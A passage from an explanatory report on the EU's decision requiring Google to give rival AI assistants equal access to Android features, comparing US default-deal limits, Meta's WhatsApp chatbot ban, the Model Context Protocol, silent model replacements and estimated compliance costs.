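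Outsiders will see less of Google's progress than they would have under the April draft, which called for public versions of five kinds of report, including monthly ones. The final measures require automatic publication only of the report on each finished feature, and Google must prepare public versions of the others if the Commission requests them. A rival that suspects Google of delaying will have less evidence for a complaint.

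These criticisms partly conflict with Google's. The user's right to bypass certification, which Kleidermacher and Liderman call a gift to scammers, also stops Google from shutting a competitor out completely. Removing that right would make phones safer from fraud but would also give Google more power. Much will depend on the terms Google publishes in 2027, especially on whether applicants can tell in advance what they must do to pass certification.

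Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed to the EU's General Court against both this decision and a related one on search data, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* (2026). The deadlines still apply during the appeal unless the court suspends them, according to Dotekománie's *Google podal žalobu na EU kvůli otevření Androidu a sdílení dat* (2026).

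### Limits on default contracts in the United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 6(7), but the search case put some limits on AI defaults. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google can still pay a phone maker to install Gemini or make it the default, as long as the contract doesn't exclude competitors. The final judgment, later that year, limited default deals for search and AI apps to one year. Google appealed in January 2026 and the Justice Department cross-appealed in February, so these terms may change.

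Unlike the European decision, the one-year limit requires a company other than Google to agree again each year before Gemini can stay behind the button. By this report's test, default placement on those phones no longer passes to new models entirely automatically, at least at renewal.

Contract renewal is still a weak check, because Google can replace Gemini's model several times between renewals, and the phone maker may care more about the size of the payment than the quality of the advice. Users have no say, and Google needs no such contract for its own Pixel phones. A phone maker that wanted more control could negotiate the right to test each new Gemini model before it reached customers, though Google would have little reason to agree unless a rival was offering the same.

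### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Access to a messaging app can be as valuable to an assistant as access to a home button. In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026. People used to asking ChatGPT questions in WhatsApp would find ChatGPT gone but Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, still there. Their habit could then pass to Meta AI because Meta had removed the alternative.

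Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area, and in February 2026 told Meta it intended to impose similar temporary measures. Meta then offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a year, in return for a fee. Notebookcheck has since reported that ChatGPT is back on WhatsApp.

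Both authorities relied on general competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. They had to build a case against particular conduct after Meta announced it, whereas the Digital Markets Act sets out Google's duties in advance. The speed of the Italian order suggests that general competition law can work quickly when a company shuts out rivals on a fixed date. It is less suited to a slow change such as Gemini's spread through Android, where no single step appears to exclude rivals. The fee is another difference, because Article 6(7) requires access to be free.

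Neither case limits what Meta does with its own assistant. Meta can replace the model behind Meta AI, and everyone who uses the button in WhatsApp will get the new one.

### Connection standards that companies adopt by choice

The Model Context Protocol is a voluntary standard that provides technical access similar to some of what the Commission is requiring. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft later adopted it. It gives assistants a common way to use outside services. A calendar company, for example, runs a server that lists the actions it offers and the details each one needs. The assistant's software shows this list to the model, the model picks an action, and the software sends the request and passes back the result. The company builds the server once, and every compatible assistant can use it.

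With this protocol, Claude might find the flight and book the taxi in the Lyon example without any help from Google, provided the email and taxi companies ran servers. But the protocol can't make the phone's chip listen for Claude's wake word, let the home button open Claude, or keep Claude running when the screen is off. Only the operating system, which Google controls, can do those things. Each service must also agree to take part, and a taxi company with its own assistant might refuse.

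The protocol doesn't interrupt a handover either, because these connections normally pass to the next model like other account permissions. It does make switching to another compatible assistant easier, since the user can reconnect the same services with less trouble.

### What happens when Google next replaces Gemini's model

Even if the European decision works as the Commission hopes, nothing in the Commission's explanation of the measures requires Google to tell anyone or ask permission when it puts a new model behind Gemini. Everyone who has kept Gemini would get the new model through the same button and wake word, with the same access to their apps, while the woman in Lyon would not because she chose Claude.

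She is protected when Google replaces its model, but not when Anthropic does. Before the decision, Claude on an Android phone was an app with a chat window and whatever accounts she had connected. Afterwards it may have a wake word, a view of her screen and the ability to operate other apps, and Anthropic's next model will inherit all of them. The mandate reduces Google's hold on users by giving more companies deep access to phones, but this also increases the number of companies that can carry out a far-reaching automatic handover. A renewal rule for certificates would address this, but the published accounts don't mention one.

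Equal access could still make handovers safer indirectly. From August 2028, a user could have two assistants listening and ask both the same question about a medicine. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, side-by-side comparison helped people judge updates. Comparing two independent assistants might similarly alert users if one changed for the worse. Nobody has tested this with assistants, and most people probably won't bother to ask both.

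The decision also does little for people who never choose an assistant. Phone makers can still sell the default position, and a right to install a rival doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the model has changed. Regulators could require the phone to ask which assistant the home button should open whenever a company replaces the model behind the current one. Choice screens have a mixed record, and Scott Morton describes the ones Google introduced for search in the EU as unhelpful. A question that appeared only at a major replacement, and listed the assistants already on the phone, would at least come when the user had a reason to answer it.

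### What equal access costs

Google complained that the Commission's draft risked "unnecessarily driving up costs", but The Star's *EU tells Google to open Android to AI rivals* (2026), which quotes the complaint, gives no amount. Scott Morton's paper doesn't estimate the cost of compliance either, so only a rough calculation is possible.

If each of the 11 features took 50 engineers a full year, at $300,000 per engineer, the work would cost $165 million. That is less than 0.06% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, based on The Next Web's figure of more than $30 billion for 10% of turnover. Even if the work cost ten times as much, Alphabet could easily afford it. Britain's bank-switching service reportedly cost several times $165 million, but Google already has working versions of all 11 features for itself.

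Refusing to comply would cost more than the engineering. The decision carries no fine, but the Commission could open a separate non-compliance case and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. On an annual turnover of $300 billion, the maximum is about $41 million a day, so four days of penalties at that rate would roughly equal the assumed cost of the engineering.

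The wake-word rule should cost phone makers little, because it applies only to devices that already have the necessary chip and Google is barred from passing the work on to manufacturers. The International Center for Law & Economics objected that the draft would make Google dismantle an important way in which Android products differ from others. That would hurt Google if Gemini's integration helps to sell Android phones. Users would lose less, because they would keep the integration and could choose who provides it.

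Delay may be the greatest harm to the public. Google has to offer each new function to rivals when it starts using the function itself, so it may launch new features later in Europe than elsewhere. One opinion piece, Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), predicts that they will arrive "late or never". It also considers whether Google will strip Gemini of its special access in the EU and turn it into an ordinary app. That would satisfy the demand for equality, but Europeans would lose functions that many of them use. Apple has already held back its new Siri in the EU, blaming the same law.

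Equal access would also have some smaller drawbacks. Several assistants running in the background could drain a phone's battery. Scott Morton points out that an assistant designed to run on the device may work badly on a cheap phone, while one that relies on remote servers wastes the hardware of an expensive one. Buyers would have to learn which assistants suit which phones, which they rarely had to consider when the maker chose both. Smaller AI companies would have to prepare for certification and keep up the security monitoring it requires. This would burden a new European competitor much more than OpenAI, although the Commission adopted the measures partly to help smaller companies compete.
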